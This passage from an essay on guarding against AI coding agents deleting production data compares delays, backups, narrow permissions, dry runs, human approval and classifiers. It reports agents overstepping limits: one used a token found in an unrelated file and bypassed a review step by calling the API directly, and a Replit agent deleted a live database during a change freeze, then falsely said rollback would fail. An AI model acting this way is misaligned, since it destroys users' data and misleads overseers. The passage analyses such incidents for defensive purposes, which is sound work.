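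Most of the remaining loss comes from mistakes that nobody notices. Crane noticed at once because his production system stopped working. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. The delay also does nothing if the agent's token lets it skip the wait.

Backups have to be out of the agent's reach for the same reason. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that the agent's request didn't affect, but Crane hadn't known about them and spent the weekend without them. Railway now warns in its *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide that a backup "you have never restored is unverified". The agent is a poor source of advice on recovery. In July 2025, as Fortune reported, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly told its user that a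 rollback wouldn't work.

Narrow permissions are the only measure in the table that can make a failure impossible, rather than just less likely or less harmful. A token that works only in staging can't delete a production volume, whatever the model writes. SecureWorld concludes that the written instruction at PocketOS "did nothing" and that only a limit built into the system would have worked. It's fair to plan as if only a built-in limit will work, but one incident doesn't show that the instruction did nothing. If an instruction prevented 99 deletions out of 100, only the other one would be reported.

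Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running its coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated space, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Crane's domain token shows what happens when people skip this work. He made it for one job, and it ended up in a file where an agent doing another job could read it. Railway's newer connection for agents avoids leaving tokens on disk and lets the user choose which projects it can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

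A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Railway's version, called staged changes, collects changes to a project and applies them only after the user has reviewed them. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) is a panicked post from a customer after Railway's own agent reported that it had erased a volume. An automated reply pointed out that his screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. The agent at PocketOS bypassed this review by calling the API directly. A dry run also shows only which volume would be deleted, so something still has to check whether anyone needs it.

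### How carefully do people check?

Asking a person to approve each command may be a weak safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of the requests they see. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them.

A company study gives more direct evidence. According to Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that judges each command, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making its own classifier the default in place of human approval, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The fall in attention over a session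 is plausible, though, because people often stop reading prompts they see repeatedly.

Suppose an agent would get one deletion in 1,000 wrong, which means an expected loss of $1,000 each time.

| Who checks | Share of mistakes caught | Expected loss per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $1,000 |
| A person late in a session | 5% | $950 |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | $864 |
| The classifier | 89% | $110 |
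| Break-even | 95% | $50 |

Even the average tester's approval is worth having, since it takes perhaps a minute and avoids $136 of expected loss. But neither that approval nor the classifier alone comes close to making the delegation worthwhile. If a mistake cost only $100, the same minute of checking would avoid about one cent of expected loss and use up attention the person needs for the next dangerous command. A company therefore gets more from approval by asking for it rarely.

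Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be true, but people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't meet this standard if the agent could type the name too. His other suggestions, such as confirming by text message or email, would meet it if the agent couldn't read the user's messages.

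### A person, a script or an agent

The break-even rate of one in 20,000 assumes that nothing goes wrong if the company keeps the agent away from the task. But somebody else then has to do it, and they can fail too. If an engineer deletes the wrong volume once in 10,000 times, her mistakes already cost the company $100 per deletion on average. The agent saves $50 of her time, so it breaks even at a rate of

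1/10,000 + 1/20,000 = 3/20,000

or about one in 6,700. An agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be the better choice, but the company has to know how often its engineers make this mistake, and few keep count.

Abdelwahab thinks people have an advantage over agents because they know why they are running a command, understand that production and staging mean different things, and stop to ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake. He gives no failure rates for either people or agents, and some engineers have deleted the wrong database despite knowing what production was. Stopping after a mistake matters most for the size of the loss, because a person who stops after one wrong deletion loses one volume, while an agent that continues may delete ten before anyone looks.

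An engineer's mistakes are also mostly independent of her colleagues', so if she is careless, a colleague may still be careful. But two copies of an agent that run on the same model snapshot share its weaknesses, so having one check the other catches fewer mistakes than it would if their failures were independent.

A conventional script, by contrast, follows the same instructions every time, and an engineer can read them in advance. If its access token didn't work, it would stop with an error message, because nobody would have written a line telling it to search other files for a better one. Stopping is a drawback when the problem is harmless and someone has to get up at night to fix it, which is why companies want agents. A script can also do damage in cases its author didn't foresee. One that deletes every volume with "staging" in its name will delete a matching volume even if other systems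 share it.

The company can have the agent investigate and leave the deleting to the script. The agent uses a read-only token to read the logs, work out which volumes look unused and list them. The script holds the only token that can delete. It checks the cloud account for systems using each listed volume. If there are any, it skips the volume. Otherwise, it schedules the deletion for a week later and emails the engineer. If the agent lists a production volume, the script should skip it, and if the account's records are also wrong, the engineer has a week to notice.
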